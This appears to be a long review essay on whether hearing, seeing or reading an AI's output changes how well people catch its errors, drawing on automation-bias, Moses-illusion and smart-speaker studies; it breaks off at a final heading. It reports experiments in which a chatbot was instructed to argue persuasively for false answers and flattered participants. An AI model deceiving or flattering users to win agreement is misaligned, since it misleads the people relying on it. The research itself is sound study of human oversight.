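# Does Interface Modality Change How Well People Catch AI Errors?

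## What counts as catching an AI error, and how often do people do it when reading?

AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks used to reach people mostly as text on a screen. They now also talk through phones and smart speakers, appear as animated faces, and operate robots. The channel through which an output reaches a person is called its modality. These systems still make mistakes, and the person who receives the output is often the only check on them. Designers and regulators therefore have reason to care whether modality changes how reliably people notice mistakes.

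Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant when the last train home leaves, and it says 23:40 when the correct time is 22:40. The traveller might read this answer on a phone, or hear it from a smart speaker, a smiling animated face, or a robot on the station concourse that points towards the platform. If the wording is the same each time, is the traveller equally likely to notice the mistake? If not, which feature of the interface makes the difference? The same questions arise when somebody has instructed the system to mislead.

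### What changes when the modality changes

"Modality" covers several things that usually change together. When the traveller moves from the phone to the smart speaker, they listen instead of reading. The machine also sets the pace, so they can't slow down at the number as a reader can. They can't look back either, because speech vanishes as it is heard, a property called transience. The voice adds a human-like cue, with an accent, a tone and an air of confidence that the printed line lacked. The animated face adds more human-like cues. The robot also has a body and physical presence, meaning it is in the room with the traveller and not on a screen.

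If travellers missed the wrong time more often with the robot than with the phone, nobody would know from that result alone what to fix. Experimenters can separate the features that differ between the two. They can flash text one word at a time and then remove it, so that reading has the pace and transience of speech. They can also give listeners a replay button, record one script in a flat voice and in a warm one, or put the same robot in the room for half the participants and on video for the rest.

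*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the cues to a problem are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can notice and discriminate them. A spoken answer with no replay makes the cues harder to access. A charming face doesn't change access to the cues, so any harm it does comes from drawing attention elsewhere or making the person less inclined to object.

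### Trust, reliance and detection

Trust is the attitude that an assistant is dependable, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting its output or acting on it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Error detection is narrower than trust or reliance and means noticing that a particular output is wrong. Researchers measure it by what people identify, reject or correct.

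Overreliance and failure to notice an error can each occur without the other. The traveller may suspect that the assistant's answer of 23:40 is wrong but follow it anyway, out of haste or politeness, which is overreliance despite noticing. Or the traveller may ignore everything the assistant produces, which avoids overreliance without detecting any errors. The distinction matters when, for example, people comply with a robot whose advice is random. They are relying on the robot, but if they had no way to check its advice, their compliance is weak evidence about their ability to detect errors.

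Credibility ratings, which are common in research on smart speakers, are an even less direct measure of detection. A participant who rates a spoken message as more believable than a written one is reporting an impression. The rating may be higher because people gave more credit to correct messages, which would not be a failure. Impressions also predict behavior poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students consult a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and told the students each time that it was wrong. The students rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet they had switched to its answer in 61% of the final conversations. Since students who gave low ratings still often accepted wrong answers, high ratings cannot prove that people missed more errors.

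Part of this problem has an older name, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on how people work with machines (human factors), especially in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias includes both omission and commission errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an assistant doesn't mention that a train is cancelled, and the traveller doesn't check the departure board. In a commission error, people follow a wrong instruction, as when a traveller turns up for a train at 23:40 because the assistant gave that time,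 despite carrying a correct timetable.

In one early demonstration, Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the volunteers with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

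Expertise reduces the bias without removing it. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists worked on a screen with the image in front of them, and the system had no voice or face.

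### Separating poor discrimination from low suspicion

Measuring error detection takes more than planting errors and counting the ones people catch, because a person who flags everything catches every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliable error detection, and they propose studying it with signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception.

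Signal detection theory assumes that each output makes a person suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the levels of suspicion overlap because some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The person flags an output when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

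Both come from two observable rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the person flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that the person flags as wrong. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

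The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag anything.

In a hypothetical example, one group reads a set of AI answers, some correct and some wrong, and another group hears the same answers. The readers catch 60% of the errors and the listeners catch 45%. Whether the listeners are worse at telling right from wrong also depends on how many correct answers each group rejects.

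| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Voice, case A | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Voice, case B | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 |

In case A, the listeners distinguish wrong answers from correct ones about as well as the readers do, but they are less suspicious and flag fewer answers of both kinds. In case B, the listeners reject as many correct answers as the readers do but catch fewer wrong ones, so they are worse at telling the two apart. An experimenter who counted only caught errors would report the same fifteen-point drop in both cases.

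The two cases need different remedies. For the listeners in case A, a warning about the error rate or a reward for catching mistakes might be enough. If they lowered their threshold until they caught 60% of the errors again, they would reject about 18% of correct answers, slightly fewer than the readers did. To catch as many, the listeners in case B would have to reject about 32% of correct answers, and people tend to stop heeding warnings that are so often wrong. They need better evidence, such as a transcript, a replay, slower delivery, or a source to compare.

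It also doesn't follow that more suspicion is always better. Peh and colleagues give the rule for the best threshold. A checker should flag an output when the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by at least

β* = (P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)) × (V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)

where V_CR and V_H are the values of leaving a correct output alone and of catching a wrong one, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. If one output in ten is wrong and the stakes are equal on both sides, β* is 9, and the checker should let quite a lot pass. If the stakes attached to errors are nine times as large, β* falls to 1. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of people taking an AI's advice: readier acceptance improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate. A voice that lowers suspicion could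 therefore do good with an accurate assistant and damage with a poor one.

Experiments on checking often contain few errors, and someone who catches three out of three has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Peh and colleagues also recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

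### How often people miss errors in text

Any claim that voices or robots make people miss more errors needs a text baseline for comparison. Jones and colleagues published experiments in November 2026 that provide a pessimistic one. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

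The first experiment, with 123 students, showed participants the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61% did if it had been wrong in all four. The second experiment, with 128 students, left out this feedback, and the chatbot's record made almost no difference. 90% switched if it had always been right, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

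Participants were least sure about those final questions, with an average confidence near 20%. People who barely have an opinion will often change it by chance, and Jones and colleagues put the chance rate at about 40% for the first experiment. Taking advice when one doesn't know is also sensible, and the chatbot was right in half of these conversations. But participants followed it just as readily when it was wrong, which is worrying.

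For the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot had to persuade participants to abandon an answer they knew was right. Without feedback, it succeeded 44% of the time, against a chance rate of about 3%. With feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong throughout still succeeded 21% of the time, though the researchers could not distinguish this statistically from chance.

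| Final question | Without feedback | With feedback, chatbot always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Low initial confidence (chatbot right half the time) | 89% switched | 61% switched |
| High confidence in a correct answer (chatbot always wrong) | 44% switched | 21% switched |

Participants who began more confident switched to the chatbot's answer less often and were also better at telling its false answers from its true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the chatbot disagreed with the participant and its honesty on the question was independent of its record. For participants who began 50% confident, their model predicts a switch to a false answer 82% of the time and to a true answer 83% of the time. At 90% confidence, the figures are 60% and 77%. If holding firm against a false answer counts as a hit and holding firm against a true one counts as a false alarm, sensitivity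 is about 0.04 at 50% confidence, meaning those participants could hardly discriminate at all, and about 0.5 at 90% confidence.

The third experiment also gave some participants a single line stating the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. Across the conditions, 17% switched to the wrong answer on the final question after this bare hint, against 42% after a conversation. Both were text on a screen, so the form of the exchange more than doubled overreliance without a change of channel. But conversation also helped participants tell true answers from false ones, because it gave them an argument to find fault with. In the earlier rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the chatbot moved to 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones after a conversation, compared with 25% of the true and 32% of the false after a hint.

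Text can also carry human-like cues, so it is not a neutral baseline for comparison with a friendly voice or face. Across all four experiments, conversations in which the chatbot flattered the participant ended in agreement more often, and the odds of agreement were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message contained flattery. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so their results do not establish whether it causes agreement.

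Participants who recognised that a chatbot was unreliable could not tell whether it was making errors or had been instructed to mislead them. In the first experiment, the chatbot was following instructions to mislead, and these participants rated "it made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "it was instructed to mislead" at 5.9.

These rates are high, and there are reasons to expect lower ones elsewhere. The students earned nothing for accuracy and could not look anything up. The advisor argued fluently for its assigned answer, whereas an ordinary wrong answer is not actively defended. The models were GPT-4.5 and, in the fourth experiment, GPT-5, and newer models have since overtaken both.

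Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026) studied a more favourable situation, in which readers had material to check against. They asked 162 people, recruited online, to judge 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could consult the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm had picked as most relevant. The rest saw an explanation written by a language model, which the instructions described as a different AI checking the answer.

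Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation. The differences were not statistically significant. But Irons and colleagues also recorded how often people accepted an answer, and this varied much more, from 65% with the paragraphs to 72% with the article and 87% with the explanation. Since 30% of answers were wrong, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.6H − 0.3, where H is the hit rate. The false-alarm rate can then be calculated from H. The figures below are approximate because they rest on group averages.

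| What people could consult | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 | 46 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 | 33 |
| Language model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 | 25 |

People with the AI explanation missed about 59% of the errors, against 26% for those with the article. The two groups had nearly the same sensitivity but different criteria, much as in the invented case A. People with the explanation were far more willing to accept an answer, so they also rejected fewer correct answers, which offset the missed errors in the overall score.

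That interpretation is tentative because, with a false-alarm rate as low as 2%, a shift of one percentage point changes d′ noticeably. The explanations also gave readers extra evidence. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, but for some wrong answers it produced reasons the answer was incorrect. The groups therefore differed in the evidence they had as well as in how suspicious they were. Still, an inability to tell good answers from bad doesn't easily explain a lower hit rate combined with a much lower false-alarm rate.

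Participants gave no sign of knowing that anything had gone wrong, and average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Those who read AI explanations reported more trust in the AI behind the answers, 5.4 out of 7 against 4.1 in the article group, even though every group judged answers from the same set. In this study, trust ratings rose with missed errors, and across all participants they correlated with acceptance at 0.57. Irons and colleagues suggest that trust may be a result of acceptance rather than its cause. People may accept more answers, infer that the AI must be accurate, and then report trusting it.

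The rate at which readers miss AI errors varies widely with the conditions. Readers missed about one in five when they had well-chosen paragraphs beside the answer, more than half when they had a reassuring explanation, and around four in five when they were unsure and arguing with a persuasive chatbot. Differences of that size within text would outweigh most plausible effects of a voice or a face. A finding that listeners missed half the errors therefore can't show whether listening made a difference unless the same experimenters also give readers the same errors and the same means of checking.

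Mouse and keyboard activity partly shows what careful readers do differently. Liu and colleagues logged 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise a 700-word article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. In the trip-planning task, people who let more errors into their final work typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. People who let in fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected the text afterwards. In the article and trip tasks, the more careful participants also tended to scroll through the task page before using the chatbot. These are correlations from tasks with a fifteen-minute limit, and haste could explain some of them. Some participants who relied heavily on the chatbot did question a ranking, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot itself and were persuaded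 by its replies.

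## Do people check what they hear less carefully than what they read?

The easiest way to give readers and listeners the same errors and the same means of checking them is to use a test that doesn't involve AI. One such test is a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people reply "two", even when they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion and have studied it since 1981, mostly in print. Catching the mistake doesn't require a reference book, so if people catch it less often by ear than by eye, the cause is the channel rather than what they know or can look up.

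### Why a listener might miss more

To catch the error, a person has to take in the name, recall who built the ark, notice the mismatch, and object instead of answering. Most people don't do all of this. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) describes one account, in which people check only for a rough match between a sentence and what they remember. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, so the match is good enough. If the question names Nixon, far fewer people miss the error.

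Speech could make such errors even harder to notice. In the Moses question, the word that shows the name is wrong, "Ark", comes last. A listener who senses something odd at that point can't look back at the name and has to rely on memory. Keeping the sentence in mind also takes up working memory, the small store that holds whatever people are currently thinking about, and this may leave less capacity for comparing Moses with Noah.

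Pace is a separate obstacle because listeners, unlike readers, have to do the comparing while the next words arrive. *Sentence comprehension test for Russian* notes this difference, but also notes that rhythm and intonation help listeners work out a sentence's structure.

Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, propose that hearing a problem might put people in an intuitive frame of mind and reading it in an analytic one, because people learn and use speech and writing differently. Children pick up speech without lessons, and adults use it mostly in casual talk, whereas reading takes years of instruction and is used more for school, work and official documents. The effect might therefore occur even if the listener could remember and review every word.

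These explanations make different predictions about what would close a gap between listeners and readers.

| Explanation | The listener's handicap | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transience | Cannot return to a suspicious word | Text that disappears as people read it |
| Memory load | Storing the sentence leaves less capacity for checking it | Very short sentences |
| Pace | Cannot linger on a word | Text that runs at the speed of speech, or speech that the listener can pause |
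| Intuition | Hearing prompts a quick, unreflective answer | None of the above |

### The Moses question, read and heard

Geipel and Keysar ran five experiments, with 1,243 participants by their count. The first comes closest to testing error detection. In it, 89 American participants each answered 30 trivia questions online, 15 shown as text and 15 played as recordings of a man reading in a neutral tone. Five questions in each set of 15 contained a false premise like the one about Moses. The researchers warned participants about such questions, gave an example, and told them to press a button marked "Wrong" when they met one. In both modalities the question disappeared before the answer page appeared, but participants could reread the written questions for as long as they liked before moving on.

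Participants caught 53% of the written distorted questions and 43% of the spoken ones, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.32). They gave the tempting wrong answer, such as "two", to 37% of the written distorted questions and 49% of the spoken ones. They did about equally well on the undistorted questions, answering 81% correctly when the questions were written and 80% when they were spoken.

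Geipel and Keysar also counted how often people pressed "Wrong" for a good question, so we can separate sensitivity (how well people tell flawed questions from good ones) from criterion (how readily they press "Wrong"). The estimates below are based on group averages.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 53% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Spoken | 43% | 4% | 1.6 | 0.96 |

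Listeners and readers differ mostly in sensitivity and hardly at all in criterion. When false-alarm rates are this close to zero, small changes in them can easily shift the result, but if both rates were 3%, listeners' d′ would still be about 0.25 lower. Listeners therefore seem to have missed the errors rather than noticed them and kept quiet. As in hypothetical case B, warning them to be more suspicious would not be enough.

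The effect depended heavily on which format came first. Participants who heard their first 15 questions and then read the rest did clearly better when reading, but those who read first showed no significant difference between the two formats. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading first put the second group in an analytic frame of mind that carried over to listening.

Practice would explain the interaction just as well. Suppose reading raises accuracy by M percentage points, and having already met a block of trick questions raises it by P. The gap between reading and listening is then M + P for people who listen first and M − P for people who read first, which is close to zero if practice helps about as much as reading does. The two gaps average out to M, so the ten-point difference stands, but the interaction is no longer evidence about frames of mind. Practice also fits another result better.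 If reading first had made people more analytic throughout, they should have caught more errors overall than the people who listened first, and Geipel and Keysar found no such difference. With 89 participants, though, they could easily have missed one.

Ten points is a modest effect for this illusion. *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's 2002 doctoral thesis, tabulates two decades of experiments in which small changes of wording or task often had larger effects. When Brédart and Modolo placed the false name in an "It was..." phrase, which draws attention to it, the share of people who fell for the error dropped from 34% to 9%. Kamas, Reder and Ayers found that participants who only had to look for errors responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions, against 40% for those who also had to answer the questions, although part of that difference probably reflects a change in how readily participants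 reported an error.

### Taking away the chance to look back

The other four experiments used puzzles instead of false premises. They measured whether people resist a tempting wrong answer, which is related to but different from catching someone else's error. In a typical puzzle, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and participants have to say what position the runner now holds. The correct answer is second, although "first" comes to mind at once.

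In a Chicago laboratory, 353 people tried five trick riddles. Readers solved 35% and listeners 25%. On two easy control questions with no trap, readers scored 88% and listeners 87%. The third experiment tested 389 people in Beijing, in Mandarin. Listeners scored 26 points lower on trick problems than on control problems, and readers scored 15 points lower. Audio trouble among some listeners left 12% of participants with missing answers, but the pattern held when Geipel and Keysar dropped everyone with incomplete data.

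These readers could all reread, so the fourth experiment, with 386 people, added a group who saw each riddle one phrase at a time, on successive screens, and could not go back.

| How people received the riddles | Trick riddles solved | Control questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 54% | 90% |
| Text, one phrase at a time | 47% | 88% |
| Speech | 37% | 87% |

Readers who couldn't look back scored about eight points lower than those who could, and listeners scored a further ten points lower. Transience therefore explains part of the gap but, at least for riddles, the smaller part. Geipel and Keysar take the remaining ten points as evidence that speech prompts intuitive thinking. But the readers who couldn't look back also had more control over pace than the listeners did. They pressed a button to bring up each new phrase and could study the current one for as long as they wanted,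 while listeners could use their button only to move on to the answer page.

The fifth experiment has the same gap. It gave 149 people twelve syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion) and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half had a believable conclusion that did not follow, such as "Living things need water and roses need water, so roses are living things." The other half had an unbelievable conclusion that did follow. Both readers and listeners received one short sentence per screen and could not go back. Readers judged 60% of the syllogisms correctly and listeners 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The difference was just significant on one test (p = .041) and just missed significance on another (p = .051). Both groups then did about equally well on three written riddles, so listening had probably not tired people out.

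Neither of these controls tested the Moses questions themselves, but Büttner tabulates older work that helps address this. Reder and Kusbit showed some participants the whole question and others one word at a time, with each word replacing the last. Between 31% and 35% missed the distortion when they saw the whole question, compared with 24% to 32% when they saw single words. These figures come from separate experiments, but they don't suggest that people need to look back at earlier words to notice the distortion. Participants again controlled when each word appeared.

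### Memory, pace or a frame of mind?

Geipel and Keysar argue against memory load mainly because listeners did as well as readers on the control questions. If speech overtaxed memory, they reason, it should have hurt those answers too. Beucler and colleagues' text-only experiments undermine this inference. They gave 100 people five seconds to answer each trivia question while memorising the positions of four crosses in a grid. Participants then saw each question again and answered with no time limit and nothing to memorise.

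Participants caught 20% of the distorted questions under pressure and 36% afterwards. On undistorted questions, they scored 89% and 92%. A heavy load and a tight deadline greatly reduced error detection but barely affected ordinary answers, the same pattern Geipel and Keysar found for speech. Seeing the questions a second time can't fully explain the improvement, because a later experiment with 200 people used different questions for the hurried and unhurried answers, and detection still rose from 13.5% to 30% among participants who got the harder distortions. Performance on the undistorted questions again didn't change significantly. Accurate answers to easy questions therefore don't rule out an effect of load or haste.

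Beucler and colleagues also found that catching the error often takes no reflection. In the first experiment, people were right both times on 19% of the distorted questions and corrected an initial mistake on 17%. People who missed an error under pressure were less confident than they were on sound questions, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), which used recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved riddles, found that most but not all correct answers involved reflection. A lower score when listening therefore doesn't by itself show that people were thinking more intuitively.

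Memory load also has problems as an explanation. Geipel and Keysar cite research in which people remembered strings of digits or letters better after hearing them than after seeing them, and a one-sentence trivia question takes little memory to hold. Wandering attention is another possible explanation. Some studies have found that people's minds wander more when they listen to a story than when they read it, but in *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* the difference was small and not significant.

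*Presentation Modality and Mode of Recall in Verbal False Memory* found that when people wrote down what they remembered from lists of related words, those who had seen the lists included fewer words that were never on them than those who had heard them. The proposed reason is that readers can use remembered spellings to rule out words that weren't on the list. The advantage of reading disappeared when people recalled the words aloud. Geipel and Keysar's participants all typed or clicked their answers, so some of the reading advantage may depend on answering in the same medium. Testing this would require having people answer out loud.

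The best reason to take pace seriously comes from research on comprehension. *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no reliable overall difference between reading and listening (g = 0.07, where g, like Cohen's d, counts standard deviations). Readers did slightly better than listeners when they set their own pace (0.13). When the experimenter set the pace, the estimate favoured listening by 0.32, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Reading had a clear advantage on questions that required an inference (0.36) but none on literal questions (−0.01). That resembles the split between trick questions and control questions, and noticing that a statement conflicts with something one already knows is closer to inference than to literal recall.

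Most of these findings fit the explanation that readers slow down or go back when a sentence is difficult, while listeners to a recording can't. It accounts for the normal scores on easy material, the partial effect of preventing readers from looking back, and the gap that persisted when readers kept control of the pace. The evidence is indirect, though. The 0.13 difference is barely significant (p = .049), and Clinton-Lisell's studies measured understanding, not error detection.

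It doesn't rule out the intuition account either. *Using the Visual World Paradigm to Study Retrieval Interference in Spoken Language* describes experiments in which people controlled the pace in both modalities and moved through sentences faster when listening than when reading. One researcher concluded that listening may demand less processing. People may also choose not to linger over speech even when they can, in which case a pause button would help less than the pace explanation implies. An experimenter could settle much of this by presenting text at the speed of the recording and by letting listeners pause the recording. None of Geipel and Keysar's five experiments did either.

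### Hearing about something new

Speech may also change how people feel about what they are told. In *Language Modality Influences Risk Perception* (2023), Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 984 people across three experiments short descriptions of the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as a vaccine strip and a wireless charging mat. Participants rated risk and benefit on nine-point scales. In the first experiment, all participants saw a photograph of the speaker and heard him give the general instructions, so that the written group was also familiar with him.

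Listeners consistently viewed the new technologies more favourably than readers did. In the third experiment, listeners rated the risks at 5.8, compared with 6.4 for readers, and the benefits at 7.1, compared with 6.7. Modality made no difference for nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, about which most people already have a view. Listeners also reported warmer feelings towards the new technologies, and these feelings statistically accounted for part of the effect.

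The descriptions contained no errors, so this result doesn't show that listeners missed any. There is also no correct risk rating for a charging mat, so the listeners may have been the better judges. They recognised the stated risks and benefits about as well as the readers did. Geipel and colleagues considered whether speech is easier and more pleasant to take in, but listeners enjoyed the task less than readers did. Listeners also felt less involved, so they may have paid less attention to the disadvantages. If a good first impression makes people less willing to object, it would change their criterion, whereas the Moses experiment found a difference mainly in sensitivity.

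### One laboratory's finding

Keysar is an author of both sets of experiments, and neither appears to have been independently replicated. The closest evidence from other researchers involves different tasks. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026), people judged true and false personal stories presented as recordings, videos or transcripts. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, modality did not significantly change how well people told truth from lies. But people listening to a stranger's personal story don't already know a correct answer, such as Noah, to compare it with.

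An earlier claim about print gives reason for caution here. Psychologists once proposed that hard-to-read print makes people think more analytically. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reported that such print helped readers catch Moses-type distortions, though it also led to fewer correct answers on an undistorted question. The best-known demonstration used syllogisms and found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. When the Many Labs 2 project repeated it on a large scale, the effect was −0.03, according to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Geipel and Keysar also ran a syllogism experiment, and it is the weakest of their five.

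## Do people miss more errors when an AI assistant speaks its answers?

The Moses experiments suggest a test for AI assistants in which researchers present the same answers in speech and in text, make some of them wrong, and count how many errors listeners and readers catch. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a language model's voice mode in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead measured how credible spoken answers seem or whether people follow spoken advice, but not how many errors people miss. In these studies, listeners find false answers somewhat more credible than readers do, and they follow recommendations more often.

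### The same false answers, read and heard

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) told 399 people in Germany that they would see or hear results from a new product called Yoursearch. A randomly chosen group read its answers as search-engine snippets, while the rest heard recordings of the same words in the synthetic voice of Amazon's Alexa. Everyone received six answers: two about health risks, two about plain facts such as the number of bones in the body, and two about what to do in a given situation. In each pair, one answer was true and the other contained false information. In the last pair, for example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was sound, but the advice on meeting a wolf included feeding it.

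After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. Gaiser and Utz averaged the three scores into a credibility rating. They then repeated the experiment with 398 new participants. They preregistered both experiments by filing their plans in advance.

In the first experiment, readers rated false answers 0.57 points lower than true ones, while listeners rated them about 0.36 points lower. In the replication, the difference was 0.50 points for readers and about 0.31 points for listeners.

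| | True answers, read | False answers, read | Penalty | True answers, heard | False answers, heard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

These figures come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models. They don't exactly match the group averages Gaiser and Utz report, by which the penalty was 0.32 points smaller in speech in the first experiment and 0.22 points smaller in the second. One of those averages may be a mistake, because true answers have the same mean (5.79) and standard deviation (0.97) in text and in speech. The coefficients give the more cautious estimate and have confidence intervals, though these are wide (0.05 to 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.04 to 0.34 in the second).

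Readers also judged false answers poorly, rating them above 5 out of 7 on average. Listeners rated the same answers about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Listeners' and readers' ratings of true answers did not reliably differ.

The true and false answers also addressed different questions, and only three were false. The result might therefore depend on something specific to those three, such as how the advice about the wolf sounds when Alexa reads it aloud. The setting was artificial too, since participants listened to recordings with nothing else to do. People at home often use a smart speaker while cooking or tidying up, and Gaiser and Utz suspect that they judge the answers even less critically then.

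### When the assistant names no source

Smart speakers often leave out the source of an answer, which search engines normally show. Gaiser and Utz cite an audit of Alexa in which most responses were of unknown origin. To test whether this matters, they randomly attributed each answer to a reputable source such as a public authority, to a poor one such as a lifestyle magazine, or to no source.

In the first experiment, readers rated answers without a source 0.31 points less credible than answers from a reputable source, and answers from a poor source 0.30 points less credible. Listeners rated answers from a poor source 0.38 points less credible, but they found answers without a source as credible as answers from a reputable one.

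Only part of this result replicated. Listeners again rated answers without a source as highly as those with a reputable one (5.91 and 5.81), but the planned test of whether the effect of the source depends on modality was not significant (p = .17). The published figures for readers are also inconsistent. According to the statistical model's coefficients, readers rated answers without a source 0.19 points lower, but the printed averages are almost identical (5.58 and 5.60). The coefficients also show a significant difference between readers and listeners in how they treated missing sources (0.28 points, p = .006), which is hard to reconcile with the nonsignificant overall test. Listeners' indifference to a missing source therefore has better support than the claim that readers care more. In the first experiment, the difference between readers and listeners was also larger among people who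 cared little about the topic, but this did not replicate either.

When an assistant reads out a claim from a poor website, listeners trust the claim less if they hear the site's name, but not if the name is left out. Habit might explain this just as well as hearing the answer does. People who are used to a link under every search result may find a snippet without one odd, while Alexa users have no reason to expect a source.

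In March 2026, Gaiser defended a doctoral thesis that included this line of research. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from IWM, the German research institute where she wrote the thesis, reports that people rate identical information as more credible when they hear it, even without a source. The institute adds that smart speaker users rarely question the answers.

### What a credibility rating leaves open

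If noticing an error lowers a person's rating by three points and missing it changes nothing, the penalties in the first experiment would mean that 19% of readers noticed the error in a false answer, compared with 12% of listeners. But the same averages could also arise if everyone had the same vague doubts and readers took off slightly more for them, in which case listeners would have missed nothing that readers caught.

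Signal detection theory narrows this down only a little. If people rated everything they heard more highly, true or false, that would resemble a change of criterion. Gaiser and Utz found a smaller gap between ratings of true and false answers, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity. But the rating scale alone could shrink the gap. Readers already gave true answers about 5.7 out of 7, and someone who would give an answer the top score after reading it can't go higher after hearing it. A voice that made everything seem more credible would therefore raise the ratings of false answers more than those of true ones, even if people could still tell them apart as well as before.

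Popular accounts tend to overlook the difference between rating an answer's credibility and noticing its errors. In *Hearing or Reading*, a short article for the general public, Utz writes that people "recognized less often" contradictions in answers they heard. Utz's example is an answer that lists the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then claims that about 80% of patients don't have them. But in the experiments with Gaiser that the article cites, participants rated credibility and did not point out errors.

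In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read medical advice from a chatbot and said whether they thought each piece was accurate. If disagreement counts as flagging an error, 42% flagged a wrong answer about chest pain and an average of 8% flagged the two correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. For advice about a rash, the figures were 58% and 12%, for a d′ of about 1.4. The experiment varied the chatbot's accuracy, its tone and whether it gave a disclaimer, but everyone read the advice. Researchers could easily play the advice to a second group, ask the same question and calculate comparable figures for listeners.

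### Is it the voice or the product?

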